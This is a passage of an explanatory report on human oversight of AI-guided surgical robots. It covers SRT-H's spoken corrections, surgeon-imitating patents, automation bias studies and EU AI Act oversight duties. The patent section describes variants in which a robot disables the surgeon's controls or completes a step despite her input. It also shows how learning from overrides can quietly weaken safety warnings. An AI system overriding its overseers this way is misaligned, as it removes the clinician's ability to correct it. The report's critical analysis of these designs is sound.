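The software has two levels. A planner turns camera images into a written instruction, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. A second model uses that instruction and additional images, including some from cameras on the instruments, to generate about two seconds of movement.

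The planner runs every three seconds on the five most recent frames from the main camera. It outputs the next task, a possible correction, and a flag. The movement model receives the task unless the flag is on, in which case it receives the correction, such as an instruction to move the right gripper away. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary of the research, reports that the planner's accuracy was 97% for the next task, 95% for the flag and 70% for choosing among 18 kinds of correction.

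The two levels communicate in words, so a person can give instructions in place of the planner. Suppose the clip applier is closing around both tubes. The planner may detect this, turn the flag on and issue a correction. If it doesn't, a surgeon can say what to do. Her instruction replaces the planner's, and the movement model acts on it in the same way. Her correction is both a live command and an override, in the terms used for other machines.

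Axel Krieger, the project's senior author, gave Medical Design Briefs the example of a robot that announces it will clip the artery and a surgeon who replies, "No, clip the duct first". The announcement gives the surgeon a chance to object before the clip closes. (The article calls the robot STAR, the name of an earlier machine that Krieger helped develop.)

Speech is less suited to precise adjustments. A surgeon using her own hands can shift a clip by a millimetre without thinking, but she would struggle to describe that movement in time. Spoken corrections are also limited to instructions the movement model has learned to carry out.

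### How corrections entered the training

SRT-H learned to correct itself from two kinds of example. In the first, demonstrators deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover. The researchers turned the flag on for these recordings and off for ordinary demonstrations.

The second kind came from speech. Krieger explained that during training the robot announced its next action and a surgeon could override it, and the corrections were added to the training data. The team's web page, also titled *SRT-H* (2025), calls this online language fine-tuning. A person watches the planner at work and supplies the instruction it should have given. The researchers then retrain the planner on those examples, so its training covers the mistakes it actually makes.

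The method resembles *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), an earlier project in which people corrected household-style robots by voice. That robot's planner rarely issued corrections at first, even though its data contained many. After extra training, it began to issue them without help.

A spoken correction therefore changes what the robot is doing now and, if the researchers keep it, what later versions do with other people. When a surgeon says "a bit lower" for one unusual patient, the training process may turn that live command into a preference.

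The preferences already in SRT-H come from two research assistants without clinical jobs, not from practising surgeons. After training by a surgical resident, the assistants recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations on tissue from 34 pigs. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) published this training data in *ImitateCholec*. Krieger told Medical Design Briefs that the system had watched expert surgeons, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's account.

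The assistants always treated the left tube first, usually the duct. They placed three clips on it, cut it, and then did the same to the right tube. A surgeon who preferred to start with the artery would want an order that the demonstrations did not include.

### The test on eight pig gallbladders

The researchers tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that it had not encountered in training. The work consisted of 17 steps.

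| Steps | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Grasped the neck of the gallbladder |
| 2 to 7 | Placed three clips on the left tube, moving back after each |
| 8 and 9 | Cut the left tube and moved back |
| 10 to 15 | Placed three clips on the right tube, moving back after each |
| 16 and 17 | Cut the right tube and moved back |

SRT-H completed every step on all eight without anyone correcting it. People did reload the clips and change the tools, as a nurse would, and the robot paused for them automatically.

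This is a strong result for a 17-step sequence. If each step had a 97% chance of success and no mistake could be repaired, the robot would finish every step only about 60% of the time (0.97¹⁷ ≈ 0.60). SRT-H can do better because its planner runs again every three seconds, so a wrong instruction or a missed grasp need not end the attempt. Videos on the team's web page show the robot recovering after overshooting a tube and after missing the gallbladder.

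Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%, far below what a surgeon would accept for a routine step. In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, although it moved more smoothly and over shorter distances. The researchers altered the instruments for that comparison so that they neither clipped nor cut, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same tissue.

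The test left out much of what makes the operation difficult. The organs came from a butcher's supplier, so they did not bleed or move with breathing as living tissue does. The robot still worked when the team added red dye to imitate blood in one demonstration, but dye does not keep flowing as blood does from a cut vessel. SRT-H also did not expose the tubes or remove the gallbladder from the liver.

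Before the training data were collected, people cleared away tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. The robot was therefore not trained on the cases in which a surgeon would most want to stop and think.

The test also didn't show how well a surgeon can overrule SRT-H, because nobody overruled it. To measure this, researchers would have to let the robot make dangerous mistakes and see whether spoken corrections arrive in time. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* reported that the robot could respond to the team's voice commands during the procedure, but Krieger said it no longer needed corrections by the time of the test.

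### Follow-up work in 2026

Krieger named live animals as the next step for SRT-H. Other projects have since reached that stage. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports that a learned system completed appendix removal in three of four live rabbits, with a person sharing control. The researchers trained it on 849 demonstrations in living animals, recorded with sensors on a surgeon's ordinary instruments.

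Training the system first on tissue outside the body did not change any of its decisions in the living animals. The experiment was small and used different equipment from SRT-H's, but it is a reason to doubt that what SRT-H learned from thousands of demonstrations on dead tissue would carry over to a patient.

Humanoid robots have also taken part in gallbladder removals on two live pigs, according to *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026). Surgeons and clinical fellows made the openings for the instruments. The study tested whether the robots can physically do the work, so it should not count as evidence that software can plan the operation.

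Krieger's laboratory has taken a more cautious approach to cancer surgery. Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) built a robot that removes tumours from artificial kidneys (*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*). A learned model estimates the tumour's position as the tissue moves and changes shape. The software then updates the cutting plan, and a human supervisor has a checkpoint at each update.

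The robot removed eight artificial tumours with 77 cuts, without cutting into any of the tumours. It aimed to leave a 6 mm layer of healthy tissue around each one, and the actual thickness differed from that target by an average of 1.61 mm.

Kilmer and colleagues explained that a surgeon often cannot see that a cut has entered a tumour, and may learn of it from the laboratory days later. Spoken correction would help little with a mistake nobody can see, so it makes sense to have a person decide before the cut. That would mean more interruptions, however, and SRT-H would probably lose much of its appeal if a surgeon had to approve an instruction every three seconds.

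### A stored profile of one surgeon

A surgeon who has to repeat the same correction for every patient might prefer the robot to remember it. *Surgical Robot Evolution and Handoff* (Roh, Esterberg and colleagues, 2022), US patent 11,389,248, proposes a way to do this with an AI model trained to imitate an individual surgeon. IX Innovation, a Seattle company, owns the patent. A patent does not require evidence that the idea works on patients, so this one should be read as a proposal.

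While the surgeon operates, the software predicts her next action, compares the prediction with what she does, and uses the differences as training data. The robot would use the resulting profile in a later operation.

1. It loads the surgeon's profile and lists at least the next three actions.
2. It calculates a confidence score for the next action.
3. If the score is below a threshold, it asks the surgeon to take control.
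4. If the score is above the threshold, it tells her what it is about to do.
5. She takes control if she thinks the action is unsafe. Otherwise the robot proceeds.

In the patent's example, the robot is about to widen an incision for spinal surgery. Its score is 94%, below the 97% threshold, so it hands the step to the surgeon. With a score of 98%, it would have announced the step and gone ahead unless she intervened.

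The software that calculates this score is called the safety module, but the name is misleading because the score estimates whether this surgeon would take the action, not whether the action is safe. If she has a risky habit, an accurate model of her will give that habit a high score. The patent includes a separate safety check, but in its examples the surgeon performs it herself, for instance by noticing that a screw is heading for the spinal cord.

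The threshold is a soft limit, since the surgeon can tell the robot to continue despite a low score. This is reasonable when the score is low only because the procedure is new to the software, but it also means that nothing in these steps would stop an action the surgeon wrongly approved.

Other versions in the same patent give the surgeon less power. In one, the robot disables her controls while it works and restores them when she asks and the current step can safely stop. In another, it detects "adverse physician input" and completes the step automatically. Elsewhere in the patent, she can take control regardless of the score. Patents often list alternatives to make their coverage as broad as possible, but a hospital would need to know which version it was buying.

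Some research robots blend their control with the surgeon's instead of handing it over. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes confidence-based sharing, in which the balance between surgeon and robot shifts with the software's confidence. In an invented example, a robot with a confidence of 0.8 plans to move an instrument 5 mm while the surgeon holds still. A simple weighted average would move it 4 mm. Because the surgeon can't stop the instrument just by holding still, this arrangement needs a separate way to stop it.

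### The filing that updates "override likelihood"

*Integrated AI-Powered Adaptive Robotic Surgery System*, a later patent application published in November 2025, is also a proposal, but it goes further in learning from disagreement. One claim covers software that collects the surgeon's feedback on the AI's recommendations, rewards or penalises parts of the AI accordingly, and then updates "decision weights and override likelihood" for later operations.

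The claim does not define override likelihood, which could mean either the chance that the surgeon will overrule the AI or how readily the AI overrules the surgeon. The first would help the software predict when to ask her. The second is possible because another claim describes a mode that can "temporarily modulate or inhibit manual input" when the software detects a dangerous deviation or a tired surgeon, though she could still override that mode or consent to continue.

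| | 2022 patent | 2025 application |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Profile that imitates the surgeon's actions | Profile of her behaviour, reaction times and physical state |
| Use of confidence | Below the threshold, the surgeon takes over | Screen shows the confidence, and the profile helps set how much the robot assists |
| Effect of an override | Becomes training data | Becomes training data and changes override likelihood |
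| Check on later versions | Retraining if results differ from predictions | Log of overrides and model versions, with a search for drift |

The 2025 application would make it easier to find out afterwards what went wrong. The system would record each override with the exact version of the AI in use and look for significant changes over time. If the software had begun to behave differently, investigators could trace when the change began.

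### When overrides weaken a safety rule

The formula for the camera distance shows what can go wrong when a system learns from overrides. Suppose a gallbladder robot has a soft limit and gives a warning whenever it is about to place a clip within 5 mm of the main bile duct. Its designers let the software adjust the warning distance with the same formula, again with *a* = 0.2. The surgeon repeatedly overrides the warning to place clips at 3 mm.

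| Overrides so far | Warning distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 mm |
| 1 | 4.6 mm |
| 4 | 3.8 mm |
| 10 | 3.2 mm |

After four overrides, the robot can place a clip at 4 mm without a warning, even though nobody has decided to change the rule. The surgeon may have been right every time because those patients' short ducts left her no choice. But the next patient may have inflamed tissue that hides the duct, and then the warning would have been useful.

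The same arithmetic is mostly harmless for the camera, because a surgeon sees a bad view immediately and her correction pulls the stored value back. But once a warning stops appearing, she has nothing to correct. In this example, the stored value for warnings can also move in only one direction, because the system doesn't learn from warnings she obeys. If a clip damages the bile duct, the injury may be discovered only after the operation, too late to count against the override.

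In Souza and colleagues' infusion pump study, clinicians overrode nearly every alert they could. Software that treated each override as a preference would soon remove most of the alerts, including those that had caught real errors.

Retraining can weaken the rule in the 2022 patent even if the threshold stays at 97%, because retraining changes the score. Suppose the robot gives a risky shortcut a score of 94% and leaves the decision to the surgeon, who takes the shortcut. After several such cases, the updated profile predicts the surgeon's choice correctly, the score rises to 98%, and the robot takes the shortcut itself.

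The patent adds an incentive in this direction by proposing to train the software until surgeons intervene less often, with at least 95% to 99% of planned steps performed autonomously in some versions. Fewer interventions can mean that the robot makes better choices or that it has learned to assign high confidence to choices surgeons used to question, and the intervention rate alone doesn't show which.

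### Designs that keep preferences and safety rules apart

The simplest protection is a floor that learning cannot move. If *S* is the smallest warning distance the designers allow and *p* is the learned one, the robot uses whichever is larger:

warning distance = max(*S*, *p*)

With *S* set at 4 mm, ten overrides would reduce the warning distance to 4 mm instead of 3.2 mm. The surgeon still gets part of the reduction she prefers, but only whoever controls *S* can reduce the distance further. The same kind of clamp limits the dose in closed-loop anaesthesia.

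The systems described so far differ in how much they put beyond the reach of learning.

| Design | What learning can change | What stays outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 patent | Surgeon's profile and the confidence score | The threshold, which the surgeon can pass |
| 2025 application | Decision weights, override likelihood and the level of assistance | The log of overrides |
| SRT-H | Planner and movement model | Whatever a person says while watching |
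| Gao's camera robot | Recognition of the scene and of the surgeon's attention | Written rules for moving the camera |
| Kilmer's kidney robot | Estimate of where the tumour is | Fixed order of steps, and human checkpoints for new plans |
| ArthroCut, the experimental knee robot | Model's commands | Filter written by engineers |

Of the research systems, SRT-H has the least separation between its safeguards and its learned behavior. When Medical Design Briefs asked about safeguards, Krieger described the planner's ability to notice a misplaced clip and correct it. That ability is learned, so retraining could make it worse as well as better.

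Kilmer's and ArthroCut's designs are stronger because a surgeon's approvals, however many, do not change the checkpoints or the filter. The filter still needs accurate tracking, and a checkpoint helps only if the supervisor examines the plan.

Researchers can also finish the learning stage before the software is used. In *EndoRSI* (2026), they improved the software for a robotic endoscope over four generations, then froze it before testing it on tissue outside the body. The frozen version succeeded in all 21 attempts, while a comparison version called "success-only" succeeded in 11 of 21. When the software is frozen, an override during one operation cannot affect the next patient until someone has tested the new version. Developers could still build a weaker rule into that version, so the tests would have to include situations where the robot should stop.

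Keeping safety rules entirely separate from overrides also has a drawback. Some rules are too strict, and the people who keep overriding them find this out first. The hospital that relaxed its infusion pump limits after finding that staff bypassed them was right to take the overrides seriously. It is important that people reviewed the limits before changing them, and that the change applied to everyone who used the pumps.

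A surgical robot could do the same. The 2022 patent suggests using a questionnaire to ask surgeons why they intervened. If a surgeon says she wanted a closer view, the software can safely update her profile. If she says the warning distance was wrong for a patient with a short duct, her answer should go to the manufacturer or a hospital committee, and the robot should keep warning her until they decide.

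## Experiments on whether surgeons catch errors and how they change settings

Stop buttons, spoken corrections and warnings protect a patient only if the supervising clinician notices an error in time to use them. Researchers have mostly studied whether clinicians notice errors, often using still images and simulated AI advice. They have done much less research on what happens after a surgeon takes back control.

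### Judging where to cut

In an experiment by Morais and colleagues, 19 surgeons judged AI suggestions for where to cut, shown as overlays on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. They accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of correct ones, according to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a surgical newsletter. The experiment had two phases and used mock overlays instead of a working AI. The percentages imply these counts:

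| Suggestion | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 123 | 37 | 160 |
| Wrong | 43 | 28 | 71 |

Overall, 65.4% of the surgeons' decisions were right. Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking would have been right in 160 of 231 cases, or 69.3%. Accepting a bad suggestion is the more serious mistake, since a wrong cut can injure a patient, while rejecting a good suggestion may only waste time. Even so, a hospital that relies on surgeons to catch an AI's errors would expect them to do better than this.

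The experiment was small, and surgeons looking at a still frame can't move the camera or lift the tissue to see what lies underneath. With no patient at risk, they may also have looked less carefully than they would in an operation. But surgeons have less attention to spare for checking an overlay while operating, so real performance could be better or worse.

### What the 16-point gap means

The gap between the two acceptance rates measures how well the surgeons told good suggestions from bad ones. A surgeon who accepted 70% of suggestions at random would accept 70% of each kind, a gap of zero, while one who judged perfectly would have a gap of 100 points. The surgeons' gap was 16.3 points, so they could tell the difference to some extent, but they strongly tended to accept suggestions.

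Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to discriminate from the tendency to say yes. Let *H* be the share of correct suggestions accepted and *F* the share of wrong ones accepted. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and discrimination is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here that is 0.74 − 0.27 = 0.47, and guessing would give 0. A surgeon with a *d*′ of 1 might accept 69% of correct suggestions and 31% of wrong ones.

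If hospitals told surgeons to be more suspicious of the AI, and the surgeons got no better at reading the image, they could cut their acceptance of wrong suggestions to 30%. But they would then accept only about 48% of the correct ones, which would make the AI much less useful.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 3 to 29 points, assuming every judgement was independent. But the same 19 surgeons made all the judgements, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

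If a better AI made 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them wrong, and surgeons accepted right and wrong suggestions at the same rates as before, they would reject 39 of the wrong ones and accept 61. They would also reject 208 good ones. Of the suggestions they accepted, 8% would be wrong, only slightly better than the 10% if nobody had checked. Surgeons might well check less carefully after seeing the AI be right nine times out of ten.

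### How often the AI causes the mistake

A surgeon may accept a wrong cut because the AI persuaded her or because she would have chosen the same place herself. Only the first is automation bias. The acceptance rate alone can't distinguish the two, but researchers can if they record each surgeon's judgement before showing her the AI's.

In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample consisted of tumour cells, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) reports that in 67 of 560 estimates, the experts moved across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

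Those 38 cases are about 7% of all estimates. This figure can't be compared with the 60.6% in the incision experiment, because that figure counted only the cases where the AI was wrong and included mistakes the surgeons might have made unaided. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a similar result for a computerised diagnostic system, where clinicians gave up their own correct decisions in 6% of cases.

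*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which seems to report the same pathology experiment, found that AI help generally improved performance. But the experts were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. Committing to an answer first may protect people from bad advice but also make them ignore some good advice.

This kind of mistake was equally common with and without time pressure, with 19 cases each. The wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Both papers present this difference as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but the errors varied widely within each group of 19, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

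### Experience helps, but not enough

STITCHES does not break down the incision results by experience. The clearest evidence on experience comes from a radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

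| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct, so a hospital that watched only those cases would not see how much experience mattered. When the AI was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. Similarly, a surgeon who has only seen a robot work well has little evidence of how well she would catch its errors.

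Cardiac surgeons also seem to give plausible AI reasoning too much credit. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated the answers of five language models to 15 complex cases. After seeing expert reference answers, the surgeons changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. Some may have deferred to the experts, but that would not explain why the changes were mostly in one direction.

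### Noticing an injury on video

Video is closer to a real operation than a still frame is. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* reports a randomised study in which surgeons watched recordings of real injuries, with or without AI overlays. In one video, the overlays increased injury recognition by 6.7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −7.4 to 20.8, so the true effect could range from a small harm to a large benefit.

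Surgeons without a certificate in endoscopic skill recognised the injury more often with the overlay. Among certified surgeons, 70.4% recognised it with the overlay and 84.6% without. That difference was not statistically significant, and the paper tentatively suggests that the overlay distracted them. If later studies confirm this, an overlay that helps uncertified surgeons could make certified surgeons worse at supervising.

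The display can also be the source of the error. The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* relays a Reuters investigation of TruDi, a navigation system that ear, nose and throat surgeons use. The FDA had received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events related to its AI. Some alleged that it had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside patients' heads, and patients in two cases had strokes after injuries to major arteries. Such reports do not establish a cause. If the display is wrong, however, watching it more closely will not help, and the surgeon needs another way to check where the instrument is.

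### Taking back control

A surgeon who notices an error still has to stop the machine and carry on with the operation. Suppose a robot is moving an instrument at 5 mm a second towards an artery 15 mm away. If the surgeon takes 1 second to notice and half a second to press the pedal, and the robot takes another 0.2 seconds to stop, the instrument travels 8.5 mm and stops 6.5 mm short of the artery. If she is looking at another part of the screen and takes 3 seconds to notice, the instrument reaches the artery before she can press the pedal.

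These times are invented, because published measurements for surgical robots seem scarce, if they exist at all. In the studies that Colan and colleagues reviewed, researchers often measured how long the task took or how confident users felt. One study reported effective coordination when surgeon and robot handed tasks to each other, but planned handovers don't show how quickly a surgeon reacts to an unexpected fault or how many mistakes she makes afterwards.

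In one ROBODOC accident, the team stopped the robot too late to save the thigh bone. In another, the team finished by hand, but the patient needed a second operation. Individual cases can't show how often either happens.

There is also little evidence on which warnings help. FDA sensibly advises that closed-loop devices explain why automatic control has ended, but nobody seems to have tested how much time such a message saves in surgery. Researchers could test this on a simulator by introducing faults at unpredictable moments, randomly assigning surgeons to different warnings, and recording when each surgeon noticed the fault, when she acted and what she did in the next few minutes.

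### The person who decides and the person who presses the button

The time needed to act also depends on who operates the control. A surgeon with an instrument in each hand often asks someone else to change a setting. *NeuroClick* (Hummel, Burzer and colleagues, 2026) compared this with letting the surgeon change the setting herself by clicking her teeth. An earpiece detected the clicks, and small motorised fingers pressed the buttons on an operating microscope.

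Twenty neurosurgeons in Freiburg, Germany, tried both methods while removing the 20 fluorescent thumbtacks from a gelatin model containing 40 tacks. They could identify these tacks only with the microscope's fluorescence mode on and remove them only with it off, so they had to switch repeatedly. In one condition, a fast double click changed the mode, a slow double click focused the microscope and a triple click took a picture. In the other, the surgeons asked a physician assistant to do these things.

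| Median result | Tooth clicks | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Able to control the microscope autonomously, out of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Would be safe in a real operation, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Time to finish the task | 146.5 seconds | 136.5 seconds |
| Errors | 0 | 0 |

Surgeons felt more in control when they did it themselves, but they finished sooner with help. These differences in autonomy and time were statistically significant, while the others were not. Thirty per cent generally preferred the clicks and 35% preferred the assistant, and several said their choice would depend on more training or on the operation.

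The comparison favoured the assistant, who was experienced, always available and had nothing else to do. The surgeons had only just learned the clicks, 35% reported mixing them up, and the motorised fingers added a delay. In ordinary work, an assistant may be busy or mishear. While observing three real operations, the researchers saw a miscommunication that led the surgeon to ask repeatedly for the same nerve readings.

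In both conditions the surgeon decided when to change the setting, although in one of them she never touched the control. With several automated machines, the surgeon also decides while someone else works the controls. At Liow and colleagues' hospital, for example, a company employee operated the ROBODOC. A log of who pressed a button may therefore not show who made the decision. The original HYDROS avoided this problem by accepting authorisation only from the surgeon's own screen.

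Delegation works best when the request needs no interpretation, as with "fluorescence on". Hummel and colleagues cite a study by Karoui and colleagues in which surgeons benefited from direct control when moving through medical images, because an assistant would have had to work out what they wanted to see. Asking an assistant to adjust a robot's path by a few millimetres would present the same difficulty.

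An emergency stop needs a different design from either method. Hummel and colleagues designed the tooth-click control to prevent accidental commands, accepting that it would sometimes miss a real one. That is reasonable for focusing a microscope, where the surgeon can click again, but wrong for a stop command, because missing a stop is usually much more harmful than stopping unnecessarily. Some experts interviewed before the experiment cautioned against using tooth clicks in emergencies. Ordinary controls can also fail. In one operation the researchers observed, a foot pedal slid out of reach under the table.

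### Remedies and how well they work

Asking clinicians to confirm a choice is a weak safeguard if they confirm almost everything, as they did in Souza and colleagues' infusion pump study. The effort each option requires may matter more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-labelled suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

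The task was not surgical, but the finding is a concern for planning software because accepting a plan can be easier than correcting it. On HYDROS, a surgeon can authorise the proposed prostate plan with one press but has to move landmarks to correct it. Designers could make the effort more equal by asking the surgeon to place one landmark before the software shows its own. The pathology experiment gives some support to judging first, since its participants did not readily abandon their initial answers. But it had no group that saw the AI's estimate from the start, so it can't show how much the order helped.

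*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists displaying uncertainty as a possible remedy, along with explaining the AI's reasoning, stressing that humans are accountable, and teaching users when a system is reliable. How much displaying uncertainty helps depends on what people do with the suggestions that carry no warning. Suppose the AI in the earlier example, which makes 100 wrong suggestions in 1,000, marks half of the wrong ones as uncertain. If surgeons catch 80% of the marked errors and 20% of the others, they catch 50 in all, compared with 39 before. If they stop checking unmarked suggestions altogether, they catch only 40. A displayed confidence score also can't help with an error the software can't detect, such as a tracker that has slipped on the bone.

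The healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, a weak source, concludes that training does not prevent automation bias and that better system design is the solution. It describes a trial in which 44 physicians took 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors, then worked through six diagnostic cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the cases.

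That conclusion goes too far, because every physician in the trial had received the training. The trial can show that trained physicians still follow bad advice, but without an untrained group it can't show whether training makes them less likely to do so. The researchers also used the deliberate errors only to test the physicians. It is still unknown whether practice with planted errors makes a surgeon a better supervisor.

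In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one. Training might help surgeons catch errors if it included wrong suggestions from the beginning, with immediate feedback, so that surgeons learn what a bad suggestion looks like. A trial of this training would have to measure how often surgeons accept correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, because a surgeon who has merely learned to reject more suggestions will also catch more errors. Manufacturers could use the same method to test their products, and STITCHES recommends testing AI guidance for automation bias before clinical use. For HYDROS, that would mean moving some of the proposed landmarks to the wrong place in simulated cases and counting how many surgeons moved them back.

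## What the law requires, and whether a machine may refuse a clinician

A hospital that relies on a surgeon to catch a machine's errors has to give her a way to overrule it. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is making this a legal requirement for medical devices that use AI. In the United States, a federal regulator, the states and the hospitals each set some of the rules. Both systems give clinicians broad rights to stop a machine, but much weaker rights to make it do more than its manufacturer allows.

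### Article 14: understand, disregard, stop

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The manufacturer has to design such a system so that the person overseeing it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is going wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
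- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar control

Machines differ in how fully they can offer reversal and a safe halt. On HYDROS, the surgeon can reverse a suggested landmark but not a cut. A safe halt is simple for a camera robot but difficult for an anaesthesia pump, because a paralysed patient might wake up. The requirement on automation bias is modest enough that a page in the training manual might satisfy it, and there is little evidence that awareness alone helps surgeons reject wrong suggestions.

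All five powers help a clinician to question, refuse or stop what the machine does, but none clearly entitles her to push it past a limit. An anaesthetist whose pump has reached its maximum rate might invoke the power to "override" its output, but she can do that by leaving automatic mode and giving the drug by hand. On this reading, a hard limit is compatible with Article 14 as long as she can stop using the machine, though a court might read "override" more broadly.

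The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) encourages built-in limits by requiring manufacturers to remove risks through safe design where possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings. A device that delivers energy or a substance must also have a means of preventing, as far as possible, the accidental release of dangerous amounts. Because this rule covers only accidental release, it does not require a pump to block a high dose that an anaesthetist orders deliberately.

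### The hospital's duty

Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, usually the hospital. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the work. For example, a radiation therapist who runs an Ethos session alone would need the authority to reject the adapted plan as well as training in reading the scan. The hospital must also follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

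Article 4, as amended in July 2026, already imposes a weaker duty. Manufacturers and hospitals must support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Which machines the Act covers

The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. SEDASYS, with its fixed dose rules, would therefore probably fall outside the Act, and a simple propofol controller might too. HYDROS would probably fall inside it when FirstAssist AI is on.

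An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, to examine it. Most AI devices meet that condition, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The 2026 amendments created an exception for AI components used only for convenience or to assist users, unless their failure would endanger health.

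The exception probably does not cover FirstAssist AI. A manufacturer might argue that the system is a convenience, since the surgeon can place the landmarks herself, but a misplaced landmark can send the jet into the wrong tissue. It is less clear whether the exception covers an automatic camera.

### Medical devices have until August 2028

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation, made the amendments. For AI in medical devices, Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the earlier date of 2 December 2027 is for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education.

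| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify where device law can replace parts of the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device assessors to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices |
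| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for systems intended for use by public authorities |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives August 2028 for the Commission's deadline, but the regulation itself says 2027.

Many machines will be exempt from the new duties for longer. Orrick explains that stand-alone systems already on the market come under the rules only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them. If medical devices are treated similarly, a hospital could keep using an AI-guided robot for years without Article 14 applying to it. Some of those machines in public hospitals may have to comply by the 2030 deadline.

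### Two laws for one device

Until the Commission acts, manufacturers have to satisfy both the AI Act and the MDR. The body that assesses the device under the MDR also checks the AI requirements, so manufacturers do not need two approvals.

The Commission can limit Article 14 for a type of device if the MDR protects patients at least as well and overall protection does not fall. That may be hard to show, since the MDR has no equally explicit rule on disregarding or reversing a machine's output. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so the hospital's duty under that article would remain.

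A separate reform could stop Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act from applying directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving these devices to Section B of the Act's first annex. Under the amended Act, only a handful of provisions apply directly to products in that section, and neither article is among them. According to Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, the Commission would have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing detailed device rules. That is a weaker guarantee than direct application.

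During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament wanted AI requirements built into device law, but the member states preferred parallel duties and prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The proposal to reform device law is still pending. The German Medical Association (2026) asked legislators in a position paper to drop the move or copy the high-risk requirements and Article 26 into the MDR. Parliament's health committee has backed removing duplicate requirements while keeping rules for hospitals on human oversight, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report.

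The duplication is mostly a cost to manufacturers, but surgeons care more about whether they will still have the right to disregard the machine after the reform moves the rules into device law.

### How the United States divides authority

The FDA clears or approves a device together with its built-in limits and labelling. If the manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to make another submission to the FDA. Since 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how they could affect benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can release new versions that stay within it without another submission.

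Suppose a plan lets a company retrain a model that marks the bladder neck and release the new version to hospitals, provided its average error on a fixed set of scans stays below 2 mm. The plan would not let the company raise the maximum cutting depth, because the plan covers only the model. Similarly, in the EU, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer specified them at the first assessment.

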